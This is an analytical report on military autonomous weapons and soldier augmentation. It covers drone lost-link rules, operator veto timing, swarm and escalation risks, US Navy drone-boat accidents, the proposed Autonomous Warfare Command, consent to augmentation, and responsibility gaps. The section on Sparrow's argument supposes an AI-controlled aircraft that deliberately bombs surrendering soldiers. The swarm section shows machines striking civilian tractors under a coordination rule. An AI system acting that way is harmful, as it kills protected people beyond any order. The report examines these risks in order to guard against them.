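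As with mission command generally, orders leave some things unsaid, and software may miss them, such as not bombing a bridge full of refugees. It may also invent a plan that nobody has tested. A safer approach would give the drone a short list of alternatives that people have already approved, such as attacking a particular depot if there are civilians on the bridge, and returning if it cannot reach the depot. This is less flexible than real initiative, but testers can try every item on the list.

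### What a drone does when it loses contact

A drone that loses its link can return, wait, abort or continue.

| Choice | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return | A reusable drone that has no target yet | The enemy follows it to its crew |
| Wait | A short interruption in a quiet area | It drains the battery, and other craft may hit it |
| Abort | A cheap munition with no confirmed target | It may come down on someone, or the enemy may recover it |
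| Continue | A person has selected the target, and little is likely to change | Nobody can stop the attack |

A drone's response to losing contact can change during the flight. On the way out, it might wait for 30 seconds and then return. If it has already locked on to a target that its pilot selected, it might continue, but abort if it then loses the lock.

The enemy often decides when a drone loses contact with its operator, because it can jam the link. If every drone turns back when this happens, one cheap jammer can defeat the whole attack, but if every drone continues, the operator can't call the attack off. Losing contact should therefore never give a drone permission to attack more kinds of target, or jamming would make it less discriminating just when nobody can watch it.

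Waiting has risks even when it looks like the most cautious choice, as an accident on Lake Erie on 10 August 2024 shows. A small unmanned research boat operated by NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, was holding its position when a 45-foot recreational boat ran into it at about 20 knots. The impact threw the recreational boat's operator to the deck and caused minor injuries, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*. Only about a foot of the unmanned boat's hull showed above the water, in three-foot waves.

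The drone boat still had its link to its pilot, who was working from home with the navigation cameras turned off. Software brought the boat back whenever it drifted more than 150 feet, but it could not watch for traffic, so a person had to. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the boat had no proper lookout and that passive monitoring was not enough in waters full of recreational boats. In October 2026 it recommended that NOAA match its monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, area and mode of operation, according to Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026).

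An unmanned military boat that waits because it has lost contact has no remote lookout. The NTSB also wants such boats to be easier to see, which a navy may not accept in wartime. A navy that wants its boats to stay hidden needs software that keeps them clear of traffic, or a waiting area without traffic.

### Whether there is time for a veto

Even with a working link, an operator may not have time to stop an attack. Suppose a munition takes 16.7 seconds to fly its last 500 metres at 30 metres per second. The video and the stop command together take one second to travel over the link. The operator needs three seconds to recognise what the video shows and two to decide.

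With one munition, the operator has 15.7 seconds for a check that takes five, so the veto is real. If eight munitions arrive together, the operator has to share the same time among them:

(500 ÷ 30 − 1) ÷ 8 ≈ 2 seconds each

Two seconds is less than half the time one check needs. The operator can properly check three munitions, and the other five will strike unchecked. If the link delay is three seconds, as CSIS found on some Ukrainian drones, there is time for only two checks. The same is true if the delay is one second but a munition needs its last 50 metres to turn away.

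Starting the checks earlier would help, but eight checks and the link delay take 41 seconds, so the operator would have to begin when the munitions were 1,230 metres away. At that distance, a vehicle may be too small in the picture to identify. The commander could instead send the munitions in five seconds apart, which would give the operator just enough time to check each one in turn. But the last would arrive 35 seconds after the first, and the enemy could use that time to take cover or shoot.

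What a munition does when the operator does not respond matters as much as how long the operator has to respond. Suppose the operator has no time to check five attacks. If each munition strikes unless the operator objects, all five go ahead and people near the target are put at risk. If each munition breaks off unless the operator approves, the attacker loses all five attacks. The operator's workload is the same in both cases.

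A single command that stops all eight munitions is still useful because it takes only one decision. An operator who sees an ambulance convoy enter the area can send it within seconds. It is a poor remedy when only one of the eight targets is wrong, because it also cancels the seven correct attacks, which may make an operator hesitate to use it.

An operator has an effective veto only with more time than a check takes, information good enough to reveal the software's mistake, and a link that will carry the order. Even then, the operator may fail to use the veto because of automation bias. If any of the three conditions is missing, the commander should plan the attack with limits strict enough to be safe without a veto.

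### Groups that coordinate among themselves

Machines that divide work among themselves can do things that no order specified. For example, eight munitions might follow a rule meant to avoid wasting ammunition, under which each attacks the best target that no other has claimed. If they find three tanks and five tractors, three will attack the tanks and the other five will attack the tractors. Testing each munition separately would not reveal the problem, because any one of them alone would attack a tank. The remedy is to add a minimum standard for targets to the ranking, so that a munition with no good target left attacks nothing.

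Drones in a group can also make the same mistake. In the earlier testing example, software mislabelled 2 per cent of civilian vehicles as military. If three drones classified each vehicle by majority vote, and their errors were independent, the group would mislabel only about one in 850. But three drones running the same program and viewing the same muddy bus from the same side will probably all be wrong, which leaves the error rate near one in 50. Different viewpoints or different software would make the vote more reliable.

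The opposite difficulty arises when members of a group disagree about what is happening. Some drones may have detected that a target is already burning while others are still attacking it. Imani and Lan explain in *Communication-as-Control* that drones sensing different things form different beliefs, and that simple ways of sharing information do not scale with team size. Eight drones form 28 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

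Orders to stop can spread just as unevenly. If each of eight munitions independently has a 95 per cent chance of receiving the order, all eight receive it only 66 per cent of the time. A commander can deal with this by making permission to attack expire, so that each munition breaks off unless it receives a fresh signal every 30 seconds, for example. The commander can then stop the attack reliably by no longer sending the signal, but an enemy can also stop it by jamming the signal.

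### How opposing machines could escalate a clash

When two groups of autonomous machines meet, they may react to each other faster than any person can follow. Suppose one navy's drone boats point a targeting radar at any vessel that comes within 500 metres, and another navy's drone boats fire on any vessel that targets them with radar. Each rule might look defensive to the lawyers reviewing it. If a wave or a navigation error brings two patrols within that range, the first shot could come within a second or two, and the other boats might join in to defend their own side. Officers ashore would learn of the battle only after it had begun, and neither government would have ordered it.

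The example is hypothetical, but telephone calls between governments do take minutes, and limits built into the machines have to hold for that long. Twenty boats that each fire every five seconds would fire 240 shots in the first minute. If each may fire only once in reply and must then withdraw, the total is 20. A navy that adopts such a cap risks losing boats to an enemy that has not, so the cap is easier to accept on peacetime patrols than in open war. Security experts in both China and the United States have called for guardrails on military AI, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A shared rule about first shots by unmanned boats would be a modest first step.

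### The US Navy's drone-boat accidents in 2025

The US Navy has already had trouble operating a few boats together safely. On 23 June 2025, an unmanned boat made by BlackSea Technologies was under tow during a test when it suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water. According to World Ports, someone had sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

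In July, during another test off California, a boat made by Saronic stopped unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a BlackSea boat hit it from the side. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the BlackSea boat striking a wave and riding up out of the water before the impact. It then rode over the Saronic boat's deck and appeared to continue on its course.

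A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, which carries the Reuters report, adds that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of that software. L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, so the explanation rests on unnamed sources, whereas the NTSB published its findings on the Lake Erie collision.

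Neither accident involved an enemy or a difficult judgment about a target. Two accidents are too few to establish a failure rate, and trials exist partly to reveal such faults. In the first accident, a boat obeyed a command that nobody meant to send, so a crew should cut the engine's power before towing. In the second, one boat broke down and the two collided because the other kept moving. A rule that halts every boat nearby when one stops unexpectedly would have been an easy precaution on a test range, but in combat it would let the enemy stop a whole group by disabling one boat.

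Despite these setbacks, US Central Command used three Saronic Corsair drone boats in July 2026 to strike a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran (Barrett, 2026, *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*). Judging from the 2025 video, the boat that stalled seems to have been a Corsair too. The strike is weak evidence that the boats can now coordinate safely, because a port is a fixed target.

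### What the Autonomous Warfare Command would do

Faults between one company's boat and another's software raise the question of who should make the parts work together and who should command them. Hegseth announced his proposed answer, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026.

In the American armed forces, services such as the Army and Navy recruit, train and equip people. Eleven combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a function, direct operations. The new headquarters would do some of both. Ryan (2026), in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that under the founding memorandum the command would have its own manpower, budget, power to buy equipment and career paths, and would support the existing regional commands. A drone crew in the Pacific would therefore presumably still take its combat orders from Pacific Command.

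Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, set three deadlines on the way to the October 2027 target in a memorandum of 30 November, which Vincent obtained:

- by 4 December, send guidance to the forces and direct the services on robotics careers;
- by 31 December, confer with Congress on the powers the command needs;
- by 7 January 2027, send the president a nominee for commander.

Accounts differ on what Congress has to approve. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by law. According to National Law Review, the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, as President Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The second account is more specific and has a precedent. If it is right, the command could exist without a new law, but the Senate would still have to confirm its four-star commander, and its special budget and buying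 powers might need legislation.

The Senate's draft defence bill would authorise a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with its own budget line and the power to run operational tests, but less power to buy equipment. The House version has no such provision. According to the November memorandum, if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That might be enough to open a headquarters, but a later secretary could withdraw the delegated powers the command would depend on.

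### One command or control by the services

Hegseth's main argument for the new command is speed. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that he wants operators, engineers and companies to develop systems together in rapid cycles, testing them in exercises and, when possible, in combat. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, argues that one command would standardise how all the services use unmanned systems. A common stop order and lost-link rule would help boats from different makers work together.

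However, the body that sets standards does not have to be a combatant command. On 29 June Hegseth created a manager for unmanned systems who reports to his deputy. *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), issued by the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), lets this manager set joint technical standards and safety certification for most unmanned systems, and halt the fielding of any of them where the law allows. The manager's authority excludes the "operational employment of military forces". Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar* noted that the office appeared about three weeks after the Senate committee backed a new command, and might have been an attempt to make that command unnecessary.

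Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?* collects objections to the Senate's version, and most of them also apply to Hegseth's. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities expects it to duplicate others' work. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute thinks it would become a sales team for robots, and notes that Hegseth himself wants to cut the number of four-star officers by a fifth. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute argues that many robots will become part of a soldier's personal equipment, which suits control at the lowest levels.

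David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute, which receives money from weapons contractors, raises the objection most relevant to combat. He fears that central control would make drones less responsive to the commanders who need them and open a "seam in command and control" that an enemy could exploit. Suppose an Army company asks for eight munitions and a team from the new command launches them. If the company commander sees civilians and the launch team does not, the order to stop has to pass between two organisations within the 17 seconds of the earlier example. The danger is greater if the new command sends its own teams into battle than if it only trains and equips units.

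Regional commanders can also build such units themselves. U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) announced one in April that has almost the same name as Hegseth's. This keeps drones close to the officer responsible for the region, but each of the eleven commands could end up with its own rules for lost links.

Central standards with local command have the stronger case. One office would decide how every drone receives an order to stop, and the commander in the field would choose the target types, area and time. That commander could tighten the standard limits but would need permission to loosen them. Independent testers should also judge the office's products. They matter more under this arrangement because the June memorandum gives the manager responsibility for overseeing operational testing and deciding when systems are ready for mass production,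 while calling speed "paramount".

### Records a commander needs

Any commander needs records to correct a weapon that goes wrong and to explain the attack afterwards. CSIS notes that the June 2026 White House memorandum places accountability at every level of command and requires that people be able to monitor an AI system's outcomes and take corrective action.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an AI agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the permission came from someone with the authority to give it. They propose registering each system to an identified person and checking its authority as it acts. A drone without a communications link could not consult the register, so it would have to carry a signed copy of its permission.

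For each attack, a useful record would include:

- who activated the weapon, on whose order, and what they knew about civilians;
- the limits they set and the version of the software;
- the objects the software considered, including those it rejected, and its confidence in each;
- what the operator saw, and when the operator approved, objected or did nothing;
- every order to stop, and whether each machine received it;
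- for a group, the messages by which its members divided the targets.

The last item would explain why a munition attacked a tractor. The clocks also have to agree, because if two of them differ by two seconds, investigators cannot tell whether an operator who had two seconds per munition objected before or after the strike.

A one-way munition destroys its own recorder. The crew should therefore save the orders and limits before launch, and the munition should send its final picture and the reasons for the strike before impact. A 50-kilobyte picture takes four seconds over a link that carries 100 kilobits per second, but 40 seconds at a tenth of that speed, which is longer than the final approach. If jamming blocks the link, a second drone nearby could store the data and bring it back. Encryption would keep the enemy from reading data it recovers from the wreckage, and a copy held outside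 the unit would stop anyone from secretly changing the record after a mistake.

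## Protecting the soldier who is augmented

A force can replace a faulty drone, but a soldier harmed by a drug or an implant may live with the damage for decades. Before ordering or offering an augmentation, a commander needs to decide with a military doctor whether the mission requires it, whether something safer would work, whether it is reversible, and whether the soldier may refuse.

### Need, alternatives and reversibility

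When planners name a device in a requirement, they can easily assume it is needed. Casey, Pattyn and colleagues (2025), in *Human augmentation to deliver an enhanced and resilient people capability for Defence*, give "Infantry personnel require an exoskeleton" as a bad example. Their better version says that soldiers must march for a long time with the equipment for an observation post and last five days without resupply, at a limited risk of injury. Planners who start from this task can compare an exoskeleton with lighter equipment or a ground robot. The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) also asks commanders to identify what an augmentation adds over an alternative, such as what retinal surgery adds over night-vision binoculars.

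Casey and colleagues cite an ethicist who would accept drug use in three situations: to save a life, to carry out a strategically exceptional mission, or to restore performance that a soldier has lost. A single dose of modafinil for a pilot after a sleepless night fits the third, but weekly doses to make up for a shortage of pilots do not. The French committee says augmentation should not become a reason to cut personnel or, except in extreme circumstances, to lengthen duty.

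French military doctors advise commanders on the mission and also care for each soldier, and these two roles can conflict. Casey and colleagues warn that too strong a bias towards mission success could threaten the independence of both soldiers and doctors. A doctor can act as a check only if the commander cannot overrule a medical refusal or punish the doctor for it.

Experts were significantly more likely to call a procedure ethical if it was reversible, according to *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare* (Evans, Gross and Shandler, 2025). In the study, 149 specialists, about a quarter of them from the military, each judged eight randomly generated scenarios. They rated surgery, drugs and brain-computer interfaces as less acceptable. The paper reports that surgery lowered acceptability by more than half of a 0-to-1 scale, but its method suggests that these figures may be average ratings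 rather than changes in ratings, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

### Why consent is weak under command

In medicine, consent is valid only if a person can make the decision, has the relevant information, understands it and chooses freely. *What does "informed consent" mean?*, a training guide produced with the British defence laboratory Dstl, applies these conditions to soldiers. Most soldiers can make the decision, but the military may keep details of the technology secret. A doctor can check understanding by asking the soldier to explain the risks back.

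Checking that the choice is free is much harder. A soldier who refuses may lose a posting or a promotion without anyone making a threat. *Neuroethics of Non-primary Brain Computer Interface* points out that soldiers may also feel they must accept anything that could help their teammates survive. The French committee calls such pressure "implicit coercion".

Suppose each member of a five-person crew has a 20 per cent chance of refusing an implant, independently of the others. If the crew can deploy only when everyone accepts, refusals will prevent about two in three crews from deploying.

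A force can reduce the pressure on soldiers to accept augmentation, but not remove it. Someone outside the chain of command could make the offer, since consent means much less if the soldier signs the form in front of the commander. The force could also give the soldier time to think and guarantee an equivalent posting after a refusal.

One argument for compulsory augmentation is that an officer who may order an attack that could kill a soldier should also be able to order the soldier to take a pill. This argument is strong for protective measures with small, well-known risks, and France makes vaccination and malaria treatment compulsory. It is weaker for an implant, which stays in the soldier's head after their service ends. The French committee also rejects "ultimate sacrifice" as a reason to use an augmentation whose effects nobody has researched.

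Letting soldiers refuse augmentation may also harm the mission less than commanders fear. France requires consent for drugs that raise alertness. During its 2011 air campaign over Libya, 37 per cent of the air force pilots involved took no slow-release caffeine, even though they flew at night. Those who declined may have needed it least, but that would be a reason to let pilots choose.

### The Gulf War waiver

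In 1990 the US Food and Drug Administration issued an interim rule that allowed it to waive soldiers' consent to unapproved drugs in military combat where obtaining consent was not feasible. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the military wanted to use pyridostigmine bromide tablets and a botulism vaccine against chemical and biological weapons.

Public Citizen sued in January 1991 on behalf of an unnamed soldier in Saudi Arabia, arguing that troops should be warned about the side effects of unapproved drugs and be free to refuse them. Judge Stanley Harris dismissed the case within three weeks. The Los Angeles Times article *Unapproved Drugs Cleared for Troops* reported his view that the policy involved "strategic military decisions", not research on unwilling people. In *Doe v. Sullivan*, the appeals court held, with Judge Clarence Thomas dissenting, that courts could review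 the FDA's rule but that the agency had acted within its authority.

The Pentagon had argued that it could not excuse soldiers from a mission for refusing the drugs, and that their refusal could put the mission at risk. A RAND study on the Pentagon's GulfLINK website defended waivers for drugs used to protect troops rather than for research. But the programme was badly run, which a GulfLINK summary lists among the reasons the FDA did not make the rule permanent. Another reason was the suspicion, unsupported by the data at the time, that the products had contributed to veterans' illnesses.

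The FDA (1999) reviewed the Gulf War experience, revoked the rule and issued a new one. By then, Congress had given only the president the power to waive consent.

### The anthrax vaccine cases

The Pentagon also required troops to take an anthrax vaccine. In December 2003 Judge Emmet Sullivan issued a preliminary injunction against the programme, because the FDA had never specifically approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax, the military's main concern. He wrote that soldiers should not serve as "guinea pigs for experimental drugs", according to CIDRAP's *Judge orders DoD to stop requiring anthrax shots* (2003). Sullivan suspended the injunction two weeks later but ruled against the programme again in 2004, finding that the FDA had not followed proper procedures when it approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax. The court's *Order* (2004) made compulsory vaccination illegal without informed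 consent or a presidential waiver.

The Pentagon then sought emergency authority under the new Project BioShield Act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld* reports that Sullivan modified the injunction in April 2005, and CIDRAP's *Judge OKs optional anthrax shots for troops* reports that the change let the military vaccinate volunteers. The FDA issued a new approval that December, and in October 2006 the Pentagon announced it would again require the vaccine for troops in higher-risk areas.

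The litigation therefore protected soldiers from being forced to take unapproved products, but commanders could order troops to take the vaccine once the FDA had properly approved it. The law on presidential waivers concerns drugs, whereas a brain implant is a medical device. Research rules would cover an experimental implant, and *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* notes that these include special protections for service personnel. The rules would help much less once regulators had approved the implant and a commander wanted operators to use it on duty.

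### French limits and allied policy

Some of the limits proposed in France apply even when the soldier agrees. The French defence ministry published its ethics committee's opinion in December 2020, according to Bourgois (2021), in *Yes to Iron Man, No to Spiderman!*. It covers augmentations that cross the "body barrier", including drugs, vaccines and implants but not headsets or ordinary exoskeletons. The committee's advice is to:

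- treat consent as the rule, define any exceptions formally, and inform soldiers of the risks even when commanders override their consent;
- always seek reversibility;
- ban genetic modification, and any cognitive augmentation that affects a soldier's free will when firing;
- ban anything that would jeopardise a return to civilian life, or whose effects nobody has researched.

The committee also says that soldiers with the same qualifications and mission should generally receive the same augmentation, unless they are medically unfit for it. This is meant to preserve unit cohesion, but it conflicts with consent, because a soldier who refuses leaves the unit with both augmented and unaugmented members. A force that respects consent would have to accept mixed crews or move the whole crew to a task that does not need the augmentation.

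British guidance is less definite. The 2021 British-German study argued that "Defence cannot wait for ethics to change" before engaging with augmentation, as Drone Wars UK reported, but the study is not official policy. Dstl's *Testing a Bioethics Framework for Human Augmentation* sought researchers to test a set of principles on military personnel and proposed an independent panel to advise on them. Under the Dstl-backed consent guide, free choice is the default and any limit on it should be the least restrictive available, but the guide is a non-binding training tool.

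NATO has made biotechnology and human enhancement one of its nine priority technology areas and calls for caution, care and accountability. Casey and colleagues turn such concerns into 12 legal, ethical and social questions, including whether different units share the benefits and burdens fairly. The list helps planners notice problems but gives no criteria for deciding which answers should stop a project.

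The United States has no unified strategy or operational framework for augmentation, according to the Belfer Center. The center wants the United States and its allies to agree on bans, for example on enhancement without consent and on gene edits that children would inherit. It also warns that China and Russia are moving faster under looser ethical limits, and that fear could make such bans hard to keep. American research policy already includes one limit, a DARPA statement quoted by Evans and colleagues that neurotechnology for a mostly able-bodied force must be nonsurgical.

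### Nine principles and a survey of 43 people

In *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025) carried out the kind of test that Dstl had wanted, on nine principles for augmentation in defence that some of them had proposed earlier. Under these principles, a force should augment soldiers only where necessary, respect their dignity, obtain their informed consent, be open and accountable, treat people equitably, protect their privacy, keep reviewing each augmentation, obey international law and consider the wider effects on society. The researchers held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving personnel about how important and appropriate each principle was when a force develops, adopts and uses augmentation.

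They concluded that the principles can relate to one another at different stages of a technology's life and could be used together in a single ethical analysis. For example, ongoing review of an implant requires health data, which the privacy principle would restrict. They also suggested several refinements to the original list.

The survey is too small to show what armed forces in general think. Even with a random sample of 43, a result of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The researchers also looked for links between the ratings and people's experience or background, but if they split the sample into two equal groups, the groups would have to differ by about 30 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Focus groups are better at revealing people's reasons than at showing how common those reasons are. Someone who rates both necessity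 and consent as important has not said which should prevail when a mission requires an augmentation that the soldier refuses.

An earlier study, *Neuroenhancements in the Military*, combined workshops with a survey of 332 staff officers, a sample size that would reduce the margin of error to about five percentage points. It tested a different set of nine rules, and workshop participants strongly endorsed three: an enhancement should be necessary, its benefits should outweigh its risks, and it should respect the soldier's dignity. They objected to implants that would let someone else remotely manipulate a soldier's thinking or senses. Consent was not among the three rules, so there is reason to protect it formally rather than rely on officers' instincts.

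### Implants, dependence and illness after service

A soldier who receives an implant at 25 and leaves the military at 35 could live with it for another 45 years. If check-ups and repairs averaged $5,000 a year, care after service would cost $225,000, and the military should include that in the cost of the implant. It should also secure spare parts and the right to maintain the software, because the manufacturer may not stay in business that long.

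Removal can be difficult too. Drone Wars UK quotes a warning in the 2021 study that veterans may need surgery to remove or downgrade implants that civilian law does not permit. According to the study, learning to live without a military-grade augmentation could be even harder on their mental health. The study added that employers might seek out augmented veterans, which would give some a reason to keep a device that is bad for their health.

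Stopping a drug can also be hard. The French committee recommends assessing the risk of addiction beforehand and ruling out soldiers whom doctors identify as prone to it. It also suggests that soldiers use the transition periods France already organises after some missions to break the habit of using an augmentation before they go home.

Some harm may appear only years later. *Transcutaneous and transcranial electrical stimulation for enhancing military performance* describes the effects of repeated or prolonged brain stimulation as largely unknown. A study that followed 300 users and found no cases of an illness would show only that the illness affects fewer than about 1 in 100. Forces therefore need a lasting register of who received which drug or device, when and at what dose. Without one, researchers will struggle to tell whether an augmentation caused a later illness. Veterans should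 not have to prove the link alone, especially if the force holds the data.

Governments could settle their duties to augmented soldiers before the technology arrives. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* suggests clarifying what veterans' health and welfare agencies would owe augmented personnel. It also links these duties to consent, since a soldier cannot properly agree to a lifelong change without knowing what care will follow.

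### Who controls the data

An implant with 1,000 electrodes, each sampled 20,000 times a second at 10 bits, would produce 90 gigabytes of data an hour. The force might collect the data to steer a drone, but later software could perhaps use it to detect tiredness, illness or mood. Dstl acknowledged that augmentation would use human data in a completely new context.

The practical questions about a soldier's data are who may read it, for what purpose, and for how long. Ownership is a poor guide to these questions, because data protection law usually gives people rights over their data, not property in it, and often makes exceptions for defence. A commander might need to know that an operator is unfit for the next shift, but only the doctor needs to know why. The force should bar promotion boards from using the recordings, and should bar the manufacturer from using them to train other products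 unless the soldier separately agrees. Soldiers should be able to take their medical records with them when they leave, and the force should delete raw brain signals that it does not need for safety or investigations.

### Fair promotion

Suppose 10 per cent of drone operators without implants score high enough on a test to qualify for promotion, and an implant raises the average score by half a standard deviation. About 22 per cent of implanted operators would then qualify. Operators who refused the implant, or whom doctors found unfit for it, would be less than half as likely as implanted operators to qualify.

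Ignoring the implant's effect would also be wrong if the higher post requires the extra performance. But many senior posts depend more on planning and leading people than on controlling drones quickly. A promotion board could test planning and leadership with all implants switched off, and separately test drone control only for the few posts that require it. If promotion to most posts still depended on the implant, soldiers would have little freedom to refuse it.

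### A drone operator offered a brain implant

Suppose a force offers a healthy drone operator a brain implant that increases the work the operator can do properly by 10 per cent. This is a generous assumption, given how little time faster commands save. Suppose also that 2 per cent of the operations to insert the implant cause serious, lasting harm. Removing the implant requires another brain operation.

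If 100 operators accept the surgery, the force gains the equivalent of ten more operators. It should expect two serious injuries, with an 87 per cent chance of at least one, and it will owe all 100 people decades of care. Recruiting ten more operators would give the same gain without surgery, and a better display might too.

The nine principles raise these points about the offer:

| Principle | Applied to the implant |
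|---|---|
| Necessity | Not met while more operators or better displays can provide the same gain |
| Human dignity | Nobody else should be able to alter the operator's perceptions or decisions through it |
| Informed consent | Weak if refusal ends a career or nobody knows the long-term effects |
| Transparency and accountability | The force records who approved it and when it was active |
| Equity | Operators without it keep a fair chance of promotion |
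| Privacy | The force limits who may read the brain data |
| Ongoing review | Doctors follow the operator for life and can stop the programme |
| International law | Lawyers examine it together with the drone if it affects attacks |
| Broader social impact | The operator can live and work normally as a civilian |

The commander should not offer the implant, because it is unnecessary and even excellent safeguards would not make the surgery worthwhile. This applies even if a soldier is eager to volunteer, since the French committee says augmentations must serve the general interest and not individual requests.

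The decision would be harder if a vital mission needed the implant and no alternative worked. The French guidance would still forbid it if nobody had researched its effects, if it would jeopardise the operator's return to civilian life, or if it affected the operator's free will when firing. An implant that only read signals and could safely stay in place switched off might pass. The French committee says lawyers might need to review a brain implant that controls an armed drone, which suggests it did not intend to ban every such device. The force would still need a volunteer who could refuse without penalty, a doctor with the power to stop the operation, and a written commitment to lifelong care.

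The balance of risk and benefit is different for a former operator who is paralysed and already has an implant to communicate. The medical benefit justified the surgery, and using the implant to fly drones would add no surgical risk. That operator could try the work and stop at any time without losing the implant or the care that goes with it.

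## Finding who is responsible after unlawful harm

Tests, approvals, limits on attacks and medical safeguards make unlawful deaths less likely but cannot prevent them all. When one happens, investigators have to work out who is responsible. Some philosophers and lawyers fear a responsibility gap, in which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible for a harm because a machine made the decisive choice.

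### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument for such a gap in *Killer robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft controlled by sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. There has been no targeting error. Perhaps the software calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial here. His reasoning runs as follows:

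1. A war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes, above all those of civilians. Sparrow considers this the least respect owed to an enemy, and notes that nobody could prosecute war crimes without it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they told the buyer about the weapon's limits. And if the machine learns from experience, it may make choices that they could neither predict nor control, much as grown children do things their parents never taught them.
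3. The commander who sent the machine is not responsible, because orders influence its choice of target but do not determine it.
4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility makes sense only where punishment does, and nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. A weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible is therefore unethical to use.

Commanders accept the risk of error whenever they fire artillery, and they answer for shells that land off target. Sparrow agrees that they can be held responsible in the same way for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He thinks they cannot fairly be held responsible for a machine that really chooses its own targets, because its choices are beyond their control. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who can decide whom to shoot but do not understand enough to deserve punishment.

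Sparrow's argument relies on a stronger sense of "autonomous" than the military one. Its steps about programmers and commanders work only if the machine both selects targets and acts for reasons of its own. Nothing known about the V2U or the Molniya suggests that they act for such reasons. Their software compares camera images with categories that people chose. Sparrow wrote that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray, so his argument is mainly a warning about future machines.

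Michael Robillard doubts that even future machines could fit the description. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, he argues that it is incoherent to say that a weapon makes genuine decisions but could not be responsible for them. Sparrow would answer that children make genuine decisions for which they cannot be responsible.

### Replies to Sparrow

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Simpson and Müller argue that the child-soldier comparison counts against Sparrow. They accept that some killings by children leave nobody fully responsible, such as the murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-olds in 1993, if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But the leaders of the Lord's Resistance Army abducted children, armed them and led them into attacks, so they are plainly responsible for the killings that followed. Giving a dangerous tool to someone not competent to use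 it is negligent, like handing car keys to a learner and walking away. They argue that whoever deploys a robot that is not competent to choose targets is responsible in the same way. *Warfare* similarly suggests that the person who decided to use a weapon may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon itself.

This reply works well when the harm was foreseeable, but less well when a machine passed demanding tests and then failed in a way nobody had imagined, because deploying it was not negligent. Champagne and Tonkens (2015) try to cover that case in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* by having an office-holder agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does, in return for the prestige of the post. This arrangement could settle who resigns or apologises, but it could not justify a prison sentence, because agreeing to take the blame does not make anyone guilty,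 and a junior officer might feel unable to refuse the post.

A different reply is that it is a mistake to look for one decisive choice. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof has shown that control over an attack is spread across the whole targeting process, as Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*. An engineer sets the threshold for recognising a target, a tester decides which civilian vehicles to include in the tests, a planner picks the area and a crew launches the drone. Several of these people can be responsible for the same death, and one person's responsibility need not reduce another's.

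But sharing responsibility widely can also give each person a plausible excuse. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) explains that for groups of drones, finding who is responsible depends largely on how the designers combine the drones' individual decisions. If every drone needs its own confirmation, the records can show who gave it. If the designers accept many losses and count only how many drones get through, no single drone's record shows whether the operation was lawful. If one drone leads and the rest follow, the decision is easy to find, but the leader's errors spread to all of them. A force can prevent some of this confusion by naming, before launch, who is responsible for each choice.

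Complex weapons already cause deaths for which nobody is punished. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Data from the ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was diving to attack. No officer faced a court-martial. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

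Simpson and Müller explain such cases with a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that a system has to meet. If a bridge breaks because a lorry was overloaded, the driver is responsible, and if it breaks because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, nobody may be to blame. For some products, a single failure is not evidence of a fault. If a malaria drug may cause hallucinations in up to 1 in 1,000 patients, one patient's hallucinations do not show that the drug exceeds that rate.

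A family that knows only about the drone attack that killed their relative cannot tell whether the software's error rate was within the approved limit. If the approval allows the software to mislabel 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles, and drones examine 20,000 of them, 20 mistakes would be within the limit, but 50 would strongly suggest a defect or use outside the approved conditions.

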